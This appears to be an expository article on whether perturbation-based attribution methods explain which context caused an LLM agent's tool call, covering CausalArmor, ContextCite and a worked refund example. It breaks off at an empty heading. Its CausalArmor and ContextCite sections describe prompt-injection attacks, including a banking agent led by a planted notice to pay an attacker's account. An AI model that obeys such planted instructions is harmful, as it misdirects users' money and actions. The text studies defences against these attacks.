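# Do perturbation-based attribution methods faithfully explain which context caused an LLM tool call?

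## What it means to say that text caused a tool call

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a model connected to software that can act on its output, such as by searching a database, sending an email or refunding a customer. The model requests these actions through tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a function and give its arguments. Ordinary software then executes the call. When an agent makes an unexpected call, its operators want to know which part of the input text led to it. Attribution methods are meant to identify that part by giving each piece of the text a score. Most of them work by perturbation, which means deleting, masking or rewriting part of the text and observing how the model's output changes. Whether the scores are right depends on what "led to" means, and researchers have used the idea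 in several senses.

### From context to call

As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer supplies a list of functions and their input formats, the model outputs a structured request, and software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model makes no more tool requests. Suppose a support agent has a function named issue_refund (OpenAI's *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among its example tools). A customer complains, and the model requests an order lookup. The software adds the order to the conversation, and the model, given this longer text, requests issue_refund with an order number and an amount.

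The context is all the text the model reads before the call. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an ordered sequence of user messages, the agent's own thoughts, its tool calls, their results, and memories retrieved from earlier sessions. The context also includes text that no one in the conversation typed. OpenAI injects the function definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions for the model. Anthropic's software builds a similar prompt, shown in *Define tools*, from formatting instructions, tool definitions and whatever the developer wrote. All of this can affect the call, but a method that scores only the conversation cannot measure the effect of the rest.

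At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a call y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a context x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A call of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a likelihood of about 0.36. Products like this shrink quickly, so most methods use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The sum still depends on length. If removing a piece of context lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, the piece scores 1 for a ten-token call and 4 for a forty-token call. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of tokens for this reason. It defends agents against prompt injection, which is text in outside content, such as an email, that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. Dividing by length doesn't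 change the ranking of pieces within one call, but it matters when the same threshold is used for many calls.

### Several decisions in one call

The log-likelihood of a call can also be split by meaning into three terms: the log-probability that the model opens a call, that of the function name once a call has begun, and that of the arguments once the name is fixed. A piece of context can strongly affect one of these terms and barely affect the others.

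Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision whether to call a tool in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model in which one marker token opens every tool call, and built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. They kept the pairs in which the verb changed the outcome, so that the model called its tool when told to write a function but replied in prose when told to discuss it. On 200 held-out tasks, the mean call probability was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests for analysis. The model's general readiness to call came from the template that sets out the format of a tool call. When Gong and colleagues removed the template, calling nearly stopped. When the template was the only scaffolding, the call probability approached one for both kinds of request. An engineer reading the log would probably attribute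 the call to the verb or the task rather than to the template.

The choice among tools has its own causes. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested five models choosing between tools with similar functions, and found that the layout of a tool's parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Names mattered less, often less than the tool's position in the list. Filling in the arguments seems to be a separate skill. *AgentFlux* (2025) split each step into two model calls, one to choose the tool and one to fill in its arguments. Replacing the local model with a stronger one, GPT-5-mini, raised the tool-use score from 16% to 60.8% when GPT-5-mini only chose the tool, but only to 28.8% when it only filled in the arguments.

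Developers can also take some of these decisions away from the model. By default, OpenAI lets the model decide whether to call a function, which one to call, and what arguments to use. A developer can instead require the model to call a function, or force it to call a specific one so that it chooses only the arguments. On models that allow forcing, Anthropic implements it by writing the start of the reply and having the model continue from there. When a call is forced, nothing in the conversation explains why the agent called a tool.

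*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The agent chooses the cancellation function based on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the customer's request. If each piece of context gets a single score for the whole call, a high score for the customer's message doesn't show whether the message prompted the cancellation or only supplied the number.

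### Influence, provenance and plausibility

A piece of text influenced a tool call if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the model's behaviour. This is the interventionist view of causation from the philosophy of science. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to explanations of language models. On its account, an explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing it cites, and a proper check must be able to refute those claims.

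Provenance is the history of a value, especially where it first appeared. Liu and colleagues trace a ZIP code, 77242, that a customer-service agent entered in an address change. Its source is step 12, where the number first appeared in a tool result. The agent reused it at step 17 while updating a pending order. Influence is harder to determine, because the model could have copied the number from either step, and deleting step 12 would still leave a copy at step 17. Liu and colleagues accordingly distinguish their traces from causal attribution over the model's internal computation.

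In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The two can differ greatly. In a case from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks for an update on a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. Qian and colleagues attribute the refund to a stored memory in which earlier refunds had earned high scores, whereas a person reading the exchange would look for the reason in the customer's message.

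Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached it.

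Their objection applies to much of the evidence about agents, which compares attribution scores with labels that people wrote or approved. Qian and colleagues had five annotators mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to an action and kept only those that all five marked. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, allow exactly one primary cause per trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. They decided against unordered sets of equivalent causes because such labels would be more ambiguous and less consistent. Single labels can still be disputed. Reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 source labels that Liu and colleagues collected (17.6%), each because another source was also a plausible answer. Agreement with labels like these is decent evidence when people have a good idea of what drives the model,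 but weak evidence when a format template or a position in a list drives it.

Security is a further reason to keep plausibility separate. In their paper on *AttriGuard*, another defence against prompt injection, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can plant a plausible rationale along with the malicious instruction, making the resulting call look like a natural step in the user's task.

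Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they match what causally influenced the model, whether or not they look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method. Nobody can observe the true influences directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

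### Necessity and sufficiency

An experimenter can test whether a piece of context would have changed the model's behaviour in two ways. Removing the piece from the full context tests whether it was necessary, and adding it to an empty context tests whether it was sufficient. If a user asks an agent to email Dana and a lookup returns Dana's address, the request and the address are both necessary for the right call, but neither is sufficient alone. If a user asks twice for the same booking, either request may be sufficient and neither is necessary.

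Qian and colleagues turn both tests into formulas for a sentence s, a context x and a recorded action y:

Drop(s) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without s)

Hold(s) = log P(y | s alone) − log P(y | x)

They add the two to get the sentence's score. The full-context term cancels, leaving log P(y | s alone) − log P(y | x without s), so the combined score compares the sentence by itself with everything except the sentence. If the sentence is truly alone, the tool definitions are missing too, and a model given no description of issue_refund is unlikely to call it whatever the sentence says. In practice, sufficiency only makes sense relative to some fixed background, which the experimenter has to choose.

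### Rescoring the call or letting the model choose again

An experimenter can alter the context and compute the new likelihood of the recorded call. Kim and colleagues do this and call the result causal in the operational sense of ablation, meaning the effect of removing a span of text. This rescoring requires no new generation and has no sampling noise, but it needs access to token probabilities and measures the likelihood of only one exact string. Suppose the recorded call issues a refund with the reason "item arrived broken". If one sentence of the complaint is removed, the model might write "damaged on arrival" instead. The likelihood of the recorded string would then fall sharply, even though the customer would still get the refund.

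The alternative is to run the model again on the altered context and see what it does. Commercial models often don't expose probabilities, so He and colleagues take this route and check whether an equivalent call reappears. This measures behaviour, which is usually what an operator cares about, but the result is noisy. A call with a probability of 0.02 has about a two-in-three chance of never appearing in 20 runs. Rescoring can easily detect a fall from 0.02 to 0.0002. On the log scale, that fall is as large as one from 0.90 to 0.009, although only the second changes what the agent normally does.

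The experimenter must decide what to do with the agent's own earlier reasoning, which is also part of the context. If a tool result persuaded the agent and the agent then wrote "the policy allows a refund", deleting the tool result leaves that conclusion in the context. To address this, the defence by Kim and colleagues blanks out reasoning written after a suspicious tool result. The method of He and colleagues keeps past actions fixed word for word, which isolates the direct effect of the outside content. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead intervenes at one step and reruns the agent from there many times, which gives a distribution of outcomes. Shah does this because the step that issues a refund often just carries out a decision made in the step before.

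### A refund with two copies of the rule

Four families of methods turn these comparisons into scores. Occlusion, called leave-one-out when applied to text, removes one piece at a time and records how far the call's likelihood falls. LIME removes many random subsets of pieces and fits a simple surrogate model, usually linear, whose weights serve as the scores. Shapley values average the difference a piece makes over all orders in which the pieces could be added. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token, without removing any text.

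These families give different results even in a small invented case. Suppose a support agent can call issue_refund, and its context has three pieces. A is the user's complaint that an item arrived broken. B is a rule in the developer's instructions that broken items qualify for a refund. C is the same rule, returned by a policy lookup just before the decision. The call has probability 0.90 when A is present with B, C or both, and 0.02 otherwise, a difference of 3.81 on the natural-log scale. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent can write the call in only one way, so that rescoring it and letting the model choose again give the same probabilities.

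Provenance is easy to establish here because the rule first appeared in B. Plausibility isn't much harder to judge, since a supervisor would likely name the complaint and the written instructions and might not notice the lookup. Causal influence is difficult to assign. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that explanations which score parts of an input assume the parts contribute independently, but here the effect of B depends on whether C is present. It is worth deciding how much of the rise from 0.02 to 0.90 should go to each of A, B and C before seeing what the methods give.

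## How CausalArmor removes one piece of context at a time

Leave-one-out, the simplest of the perturbation methods, needs only one deletion for each piece of context. For a piece X, a context C and a call Y, the score is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A score of zero means the call is as likely without a piece of context as with it, and a negative score means the piece made the call less likely. CausalArmor, Kim and colleagues' defence against prompt injection, uses these scores to judge whether a risky tool call came from the user's request or from text an attacker planted in a tool result.

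### The check before a risky call

Kim and colleagues divide the context into three parts: the user's request; trusted material, such as the developer's instructions and the tool definitions; and tool results, which outsiders may have written. CausalArmor scores only the request and the tool results. It runs this check when the agent proposes what the paper calls a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or executing code, but not when the agent searches or reads.

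In a normal run the agent sends money because the user asked it to, so deleting the request should hurt the call most. In a successful injection the planted text drives the call. Deleting the request should then change little, while deleting the tool result should make the call very unlikely. CausalArmor flags a tool result S when its score per token exceeds that of the user's request U, less a margin τ:

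Δ(S)/n > Δ(U)/n − τ

Here n is the number of tokens in the scored output. The default margin τ is zero, so the check flags any tool result that scores higher than the request. Raising τ makes the check stricter, until it flags every tool result. When τ is zero, n cancels out of the comparison, so dividing by length only matters for other margins. Kim and colleagues don't raise an alarm just because the request scores low, since a confused agent can also make calls that have little to do with what the user wanted.

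Suppose an agent has read four tool results and proposes a bank transfer 40 tokens long. With invented numbers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. CausalArmor builds six versions of the context: the full one, one without the user's request, and four that each lack one tool result.
2. A proxy model, the small open model Gemma-3-12B-IT, computes the log-probability of the same transfer under all six versions in a single batch. It comes to −6 with the full context, −8 without the request, −66 without the third tool result, and about −6 in the remaining cases.
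3. Subtracting and dividing by 40 gives the request 0.05 per token and the third tool result 1.5. CausalArmor flags the third tool result.
4. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rewrites the flagged result. Its prompt includes the user's request and tells it to strip out instructions and keep the relevant facts.
5. CausalArmor replaces the text of every message the agent wrote after the flagged result with a placeholder. The agent then chooses its action again from the cleaned context.

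If no tool result outscores the request, the original call goes ahead unchanged.

### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

Kim and colleagues ran most of their experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents with 70 tools and 629 injection tasks. They tested three agent models against the benchmark's standard attack text and two new ones, in case the standard text was in recent models' training data. The scores pooled over the benchmark followed the expected pattern. In benign runs, the user's request had the largest influence on privileged calls. In attacked runs, its score fell sharply, often to about zero, and the score of the injected tool result rose sharply. After the rewriting step, the request again had the largest influence.

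The table compares CausalArmor with no defence and with PromptArmor, which has a language model clean the tool results without computing attribution. Attack success was measured with the standard attack text. Latency is relative to the same agent with no defence.

| Agent model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Latency, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | None | 53.6% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
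| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0.0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0.0% | 1.27 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

On the two new attack texts, CausalArmor also kept attack success below 0.5% for every model. The agents continued to complete tasks under attack. With the standard attack text, Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 50.9% of tasks with CausalArmor and 32.5% without it. CausalArmor lowered the completion rate by less than half a percentage point for Claude-4-Sonnet and by a little over three points for Gemini-3-Pro.

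DoomArena is a harder test. Its retail setting has 115 tasks in which the agent talks with a simulated customer while a second language model reads the conversation, writes attacks to fit it and plants them in the product catalogue. Without a defence, Gemini-3-Pro carried out the attacker's instruction 88.9% of the time. CausalArmor cut that to 3.7%, while benign task completion fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and latency rose by 38%. PiGuard, a classifier trained to spot injected text, reached a similar 5.6% but lowered benign task completion to 55.1%. Kim and colleagues don't report task completion under attack, because the attacker can delete information the agent needs, and the agent then can't finish the task under any defence.

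### Detecting an attack and explaining a call

CausalArmor works well as a guard on these benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the attribution scores, because attack success also depends on the rewriting model, and PromptArmor gets attack success just as low without scores. Attribution lets CausalArmor leave most tool results alone, which accounts for its better task completion and speed. This would not be safe if the scores often failed to pick out the injected result, so the experiments are good evidence that leave-one-out separates attacked calls from normal ones.

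That separation only requires the two scores to be in the right order. Suppose the true influence of the user's request on an injected call is 0.2 and that of the injected tool result is 3. If the proxy model gives 1 and 1.5, CausalArmor still flags the right text and stops the attack, although the first score is five times too high and the second is half what it should be. An engineer who read those scores as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the user's request contributed substantially to the call.

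Accurate scores can also produce a false alarm. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the bill in a file. Without the file, the model has to guess the account number, and ten unpredictable digits alone lower the call's natural-log probability by about 23. Deleting the request may well lower it less, since a file containing an unpaid bill still makes a payment fairly likely. The file would then correctly score higher than the request, because it supplied most of the call's content, and CausalArmor would send it for rewriting even though it is harmless.

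Something like this may explain why task completion in benign runs fell by about seven points for Claude-4-Sonnet and six for Gemini-3-Pro, although it rose by almost three for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so some of the difference could be noise. The latency figures also fit this explanation. *Causal Armor*, the slides for a July talk about the defence (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), puts the overhead of scoring at about 10% of one call to the agent model, but benign latency on AgentDojo rose by 22% to 30%. Much of the remainder probably comes from rewriting tool results and choosing again, which happens only after a flag.

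A mathematical guarantee in the paper is similarly independent of the scores' accuracy. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of a successful attack over a run of T steps, with M malicious tools available, is at most

T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

β is the agent's preference, in log-probability, for the right action over any malicious one once the suspicious text is gone. γ is the further advantage that the rewritten text gives the right action. With ten steps, five malicious tools and β + γ equal to 10, the bound is about 0.2%. The proof assumes that both quantities are positive, which amounts to assuming a capable agent and a capable rewriter. The leave-one-out scores matter only in choosing which tool results to rewrite, and the bound holds whatever their values if the two assumptions do.

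The agent models in these experiments run behind commercial interfaces that don't return the log-probability of a fixed text, so CausalArmor computes every score with a separate proxy model. The scores therefore measure how the proxy, rather than the agent, responds when a piece of context is removed. Kim and colleagues rely on earlier findings that leave-one-out scores transfer well between models of different sizes. They also tested proxy models from three families, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral, with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. Gemma gave the best balance of security and speed, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its being related to Gemini.

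This ablation measured attack success, which could be the same under many different sets of scores, so it doesn't show whether the proxy's scores match the larger model's. Kim and colleagues call this match "the remaining open question" in their slides. The uncertainty is tolerable for a guard but serious for someone investigating why Gemini issued a particular refund, because Gemini's own leave-one-out scores for that refund are unknown.

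CausalArmor also never removes or scores the developer's instructions, the tool definitions or the agent's own earlier messages. That makes sense in a defence, because an outside attacker usually can't write to the first two. But an explanation of an ordinary call would need to include them, because a format template or a tool's parameter layout can strongly affect what the model does.

### Influence through the agent's own reasoning

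The agent's earlier messages are also a problem, because they can carry the influence of a piece of context that the experimenter has deleted. In one AgentDojo run that Kim and colleagues describe, the user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announces a rent increase of 100, but an attacker has added a passage claiming that the full text will appear only after a payment to a certain account. The agent writes in its reasoning that it must make this payment, looks up recent transactions to find a detail it needs, and then states in further reasoning what it will send and to whom.

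By that point the agent's own summary contains the whole plan, including the account number. The agent can act on the summary alone, and in this run it did, sending the money even though Kim and colleagues had cleaned the notice. When they also blanked out the reasoning, the agent went back to the user's request and looked up the scheduled rent payment to raise it by 100.

Averaged over all models and attacks, attack success was 0.29% with this masking and 1.75% without it. The difference is small in absolute terms because most attacks already failed once the tool result was clean. In the additional attacks that succeeded without masking, the agent pursued a plan after its original source was removed. Masking did not reduce task completion in benign runs, which was 75.1% with it and 74.6% without.

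CausalArmor computes its scores with the agent's reasoning still in the context and masks the reasoning only after it has flagged something, so the masking doesn't affect the scores. Suppose a call has probability 0.95 when both a tool result and the reasoning based on it are present, 0.90 when only the reasoning remains, and 0.01 when both are gone. Leave-one-out gives the tool result a score of 0.05 on the log scale, which is its direct effect on the final step. Its total effect, which includes its influence through the reasoning, is 4.55. Someone who wants to know what led to the call usually means the total effect.

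Reasoning written in the same turn as the call is less of a problem, because Kim and colleagues include it in the text they score. If the agent thinks "the notice requires a payment" and then makes the payment, deleting the notice lowers the likelihood of that thought, and the drop counts towards the notice's score. But the score then covers the thought as well as the call, so a tool result that the agent discusses at length can score highly even if the agent would have made the same call without it.

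*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats this as a general fault of context attribution. Its method measures how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, then traces influence from the prompt through the generated text to the output. This gives a prompt token credit for what it contributed through intermediate reasoning. According to the paper, methods that skip the intermediate steps credit the wrong parts of the prompt.

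How much they miss probably depends on when the call comes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked the relative influence of the original input as four models worked on maths, knowledge and logic problems. That influence generally fell over roughly the first 20% to 40% of the output, while the models built up their own reasoning, then rose to a peak between the middle and about 80% of the way through. The suggested reason for the rise is that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but this is unconfirmed. The models reasoned in a single stretch, without tools. If agents behave similarly, the same tool result could get a low score for a call made mid-plan and a higher one for a call made after the agent went back to check its sources.

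### Redundant copies and the refund

Repetition in the context affects leave-one-out in the same way as a summary in the agent's reasoning, because both provide a second copy of the information. The refund example isolates the effect of repetition. With the full context, the call has probability 0.90. Removing the complaint (A) lowers this to 0.02, so A scores 0.88, measured as the drop in probability. The refund rule appears in both the developer's instructions (B) and the policy lookup (C), so removing either one leaves the probability at 0.90, and each scores 0. Removing B and C together lowers the probability by 0.88, as much as removing A.

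These scores are easy to misread because A's 0.88 equals the full rise from 0.02 to 0.90, so A seems to explain all of it. If the policy lookup had never run, A and B would each have scored 0.88, for a total of 1.76, twice the rise. The lookup gave the agent no new information, yet it lowered B's score from 0.88 to 0.

CausalArmor would handle this refund correctly. It would not score B, which is trusted, and it would score the complaint above the lookup and let the refund through. An engineer relying on the same scores would learn that the complaint mattered but would see nothing about the refund policy.

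Each zero is still the right answer to the narrow question of whether the agent would have made the call without that one piece. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this question from two others: whether the output depends on the fact at all, and which copy the model read. Deleting every copy shows whether the output depends on the fact. No pattern of deletions can show which copy the model read, because a model that read only B but would have used C if B were missing behaves just like one that read only C but would have used B if C were missing.

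Yuan and colleagues measured how often the first two questions have different answers, using long documents in which the same figure might appear in a chart and again in the text. They gave four models six-page inputs that contained at least two copies of a fact, and looked at the questions each model answered correctly. When they covered the location that the benchmark's annotators had marked, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but changed when all the copies were. Covering random text of the same area changed only 4% to 10%. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), and the inputs were chosen because they contained copies, so the figures measure how badly single deletions do when there is a copy, not how often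 there is one. In a random sample of questions from one benchmark, about a fifth had a copy outside the marked location. An agent's context may well contain more copies, since agents often look up the same record twice and repeat details from one call to the next.

Some copies are in the model's weights, where an experimenter can't remove them. A model trained on thousands of customer-service exchanges may treat a broken item as eligible for a refund even when the context doesn't contain the rule. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether leave-one-out can show if an answer came from retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The answer came from the passages if the model repeated the false value, and from memory if it gave the original.

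Leave-one-out scores separated the two groups only weakly in the six open models that Abbas and colleagues tested. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the results ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, and the highest came from a model with only six answers from memory. Removing all the passages at once did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. Abbas and colleagues explain that when the evidence is redundant, the model can produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so removing one passage barely lowers the value's likelihood, whichever source the model used. Their models answered factual questions and had at most 14 billion parameters, but the explanation doesn't depend on the task or the model size.

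A low score therefore has at least two possible causes, and assuming one of them is risky. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to label each context segment as real support for the output or as something the model mostly knew already. The method sets negative scores to zero and counts a segment as support if its share of the total score is at least 1/k, where k is the number of segments. In the refund example, A's share is 100%, while B and C, the two copies of the refund policy, have none. The rule would label the policy as prior knowledge, although the agent almost never issues the refund when both copies are missing.

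*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that credits a piece of context only for what the rest of the context can't supply, and treats the resulting shift of credit away from duplicates as desirable. Otherwise, a document pasted in five times could look more important than one pasted in once. This approach is sensible when the aim is to find text that contributes something unique. It suits the refund example less well, because the engineer needs to know that the policy mattered, and under this principle neither copy of the policy gets credit.

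Deleting all copies of a fact together recovers the missing dependence, if someone can find the copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model search each document for restatements of a fact, then covered all the ones it accepted. For each of the three models they compared fully, this closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy. But the search looks for the same fact in different words, and pieces can also substitute for each other without sharing a fact. For example, either a manager's approval or a low purchase price might be enough for an agent to place an order. Kim and colleagues note that their single deletions can miss effects that arise only when several pieces change together, and suggest testing groups in future work. This is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly. A context of 20 pieces needs only 20 single deletions, but it has 190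 pairs and more than a million subsets.

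## How ContextCite fits a linear model to random deletions

A random sample of those subsets can replace the full million if the pieces affect the call in a simple enough way. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on this. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016 to explain any classifier's output without looking inside the classifier. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) set out its steps in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants. To explain the rating of a film review, for example, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, records the classifier's output for each, and fits its surrogate model to the results. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, since the surrogate only has to be accurate near that input.

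In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to text generated by a language model. Their method, ContextCite, scores each sentence in a context by how much it contributed to a response. They tested it on question answering and summarisation, and later studies of agents use it for comparison.

### From random deletions to scores

To explain a tool call, ContextCite would treat the call as the response and proceed as follows:

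1. It splits the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. It draws n random subsets of the pieces, keeping each piece with probability 1/2. A list v of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted) describes each subset.
3. For each subset, it deletes the missing pieces and rescores the recorded call, which gives a probability f(v).
4. It converts each probability to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
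5. It fits a linear model that predicts g(v) from v.
6. It reads the weight of each piece as that piece's score.

The fourth step uses logits because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. A logit can be any real number. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 2.2, and 0.02 becomes −3.9.

The fifth step finds the weights w and a constant b that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ [g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

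Here w·vᵢ is the sum of the weights of the pieces kept in the i-th subset, so the first term measures how badly the linear model predicts the n results. The second term penalises large weights and sets the weights of unhelpful pieces to exactly zero. Statisticians call this combination LASSO regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set λ to 0.01.

Without the penalty, a context of 98 sentences would need at least 99 deletions, one for each unknown. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted one such context with only 32. This can work when few pieces matter, because the number of deletions LASSO needs then grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of pieces and k is the number that affect the response. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more, and usually found only a handful of relevant sentences, even in long contexts.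 But the k log d result assumes that the effects of the pieces add together. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) points out that surrogate methods have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models and can fail when pieces interact.

Using 32 deletions takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the passes can run in parallel. The same passes can be reused to score any part of the response, so an engineer could get separate scores for a tool call's function name and each of its arguments with almost no extra compute. This would help with calls like the airline cancellation.

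Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of a piece when everything else is present. A ContextCite weight is roughly the average effect of a piece when about half of the other pieces are missing, because ContextCite counts all subsets equally, whereas LIME favors those close to the original. The agent never read any of these partial contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend this choice because they found that one linear model often fits all the subsets well. They also tried weighting the subsets to yield Shapley values, but this picked out less influential sentences, especially when there were few deletions.

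Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. In one of their examples, a text states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" becomes John. An agent's context has many links like this, such as a tool result that makes little sense without the call that requested it. (*LIME-LLM* avoids broken text by rewriting the input (2026) instead of masking words.)

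### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The first removes the k highest-scoring pieces together and measures the fall in the response's log-probability:

log P(response | context) − log P(response | context without the top k pieces)

A larger fall means the method found more influential pieces. The second test, the linear datamodeling score, evaluates the scores of all the pieces. It draws new random subsets, adds up the scores of the pieces kept in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A result of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities.

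They ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require combining several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of semantic similarity. Using up to 256 deletions could improve the results. The Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many passes on them as ContextCite did with 32 deletions. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most influential deletion, so any advantage ContextCite has must be in predicting the effect of deleting several pieces at once.

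A smaller experiment on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. When the pieces were words instead of sentences, ContextCite still did at least as well as the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a response depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. ContextCite has since become a reference point for methods that need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method that learns to predict the effects of deletions from a model's attention weights, and calls a surrogate fitted with enough deletions "an oracle of sorts" for that method.

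The experiment closest to an agent's situation involved prompt injection. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in articles and checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones on Phi-3-mini, and for 90 of 91 optimised attacks of another type on Llama-3-8B. One of the handwritten attacks it ranked lower changed only a detail of the answer, and the rest of the answer still drew on the article.

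ContextCite was probably right in one case that looked like a miss. An optimised string planted in an article about a town in New York was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it, and the model did refuse. ContextCite gave the highest score to one of the article's own sentences, about a war protester who set himself on fire. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the planted string, the model still refused, so that sentence seems to have been the real cause. A test that treats the planted text as the right answer would count this as an error.

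### The refund as a linear fit

The refund example consists of the complaint (A) and two copies of the refund rule (B in the developer's instructions, C in the policy lookup). These three parts have only eight subsets, so the linear model can be fitted by hand, without random sampling. Ordinary least squares, with every subset counted equally and no penalty, gives A a weight of 0.66 and B and C weights of 0.22 each, with a constant of −0.20.

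| Pieces kept | Actual probability of the refund | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each weight is the average change in probability from adding that source, taken over the four combinations of the other two. Adding B raises the probability by 0.88 when A is present and C is absent, and does nothing in the other three combinations, so its weight is a quarter of 0.88. Adding A raises the probability by 0.88 in three of its four combinations, so its weight is three quarters of 0.88. This improves on leave-one-out, which gave both copies of the policy zero, because an engineer reading these weights would at least see that the policy mattered.

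The linear model explains about 73% of the variance in the eight probabilities. Fitting logits instead gives A a weight of 4.57 and B and C weights of 1.52 each, but the fit still explains 73%, because the call has only two possible probabilities and converting them just stretches the scale. In the probability fit, the largest error is for the complaint alone, where the model predicts 0.46 and the true probability is 0.02. No set of three weights can avoid errors like this, because the complaint has no effect without a copy of the policy.

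Both tests from Cohen-Wang and colleagues would still favour this fit. Removing A, the top-scoring piece, lowers the probability as far as possible. Over the eight subsets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the leave-one-out scores. Good results on these tests show that the scores order the subsets fairly well, but the prediction for a particular subset can still be far off.

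### Duplicates and pieces that work only together

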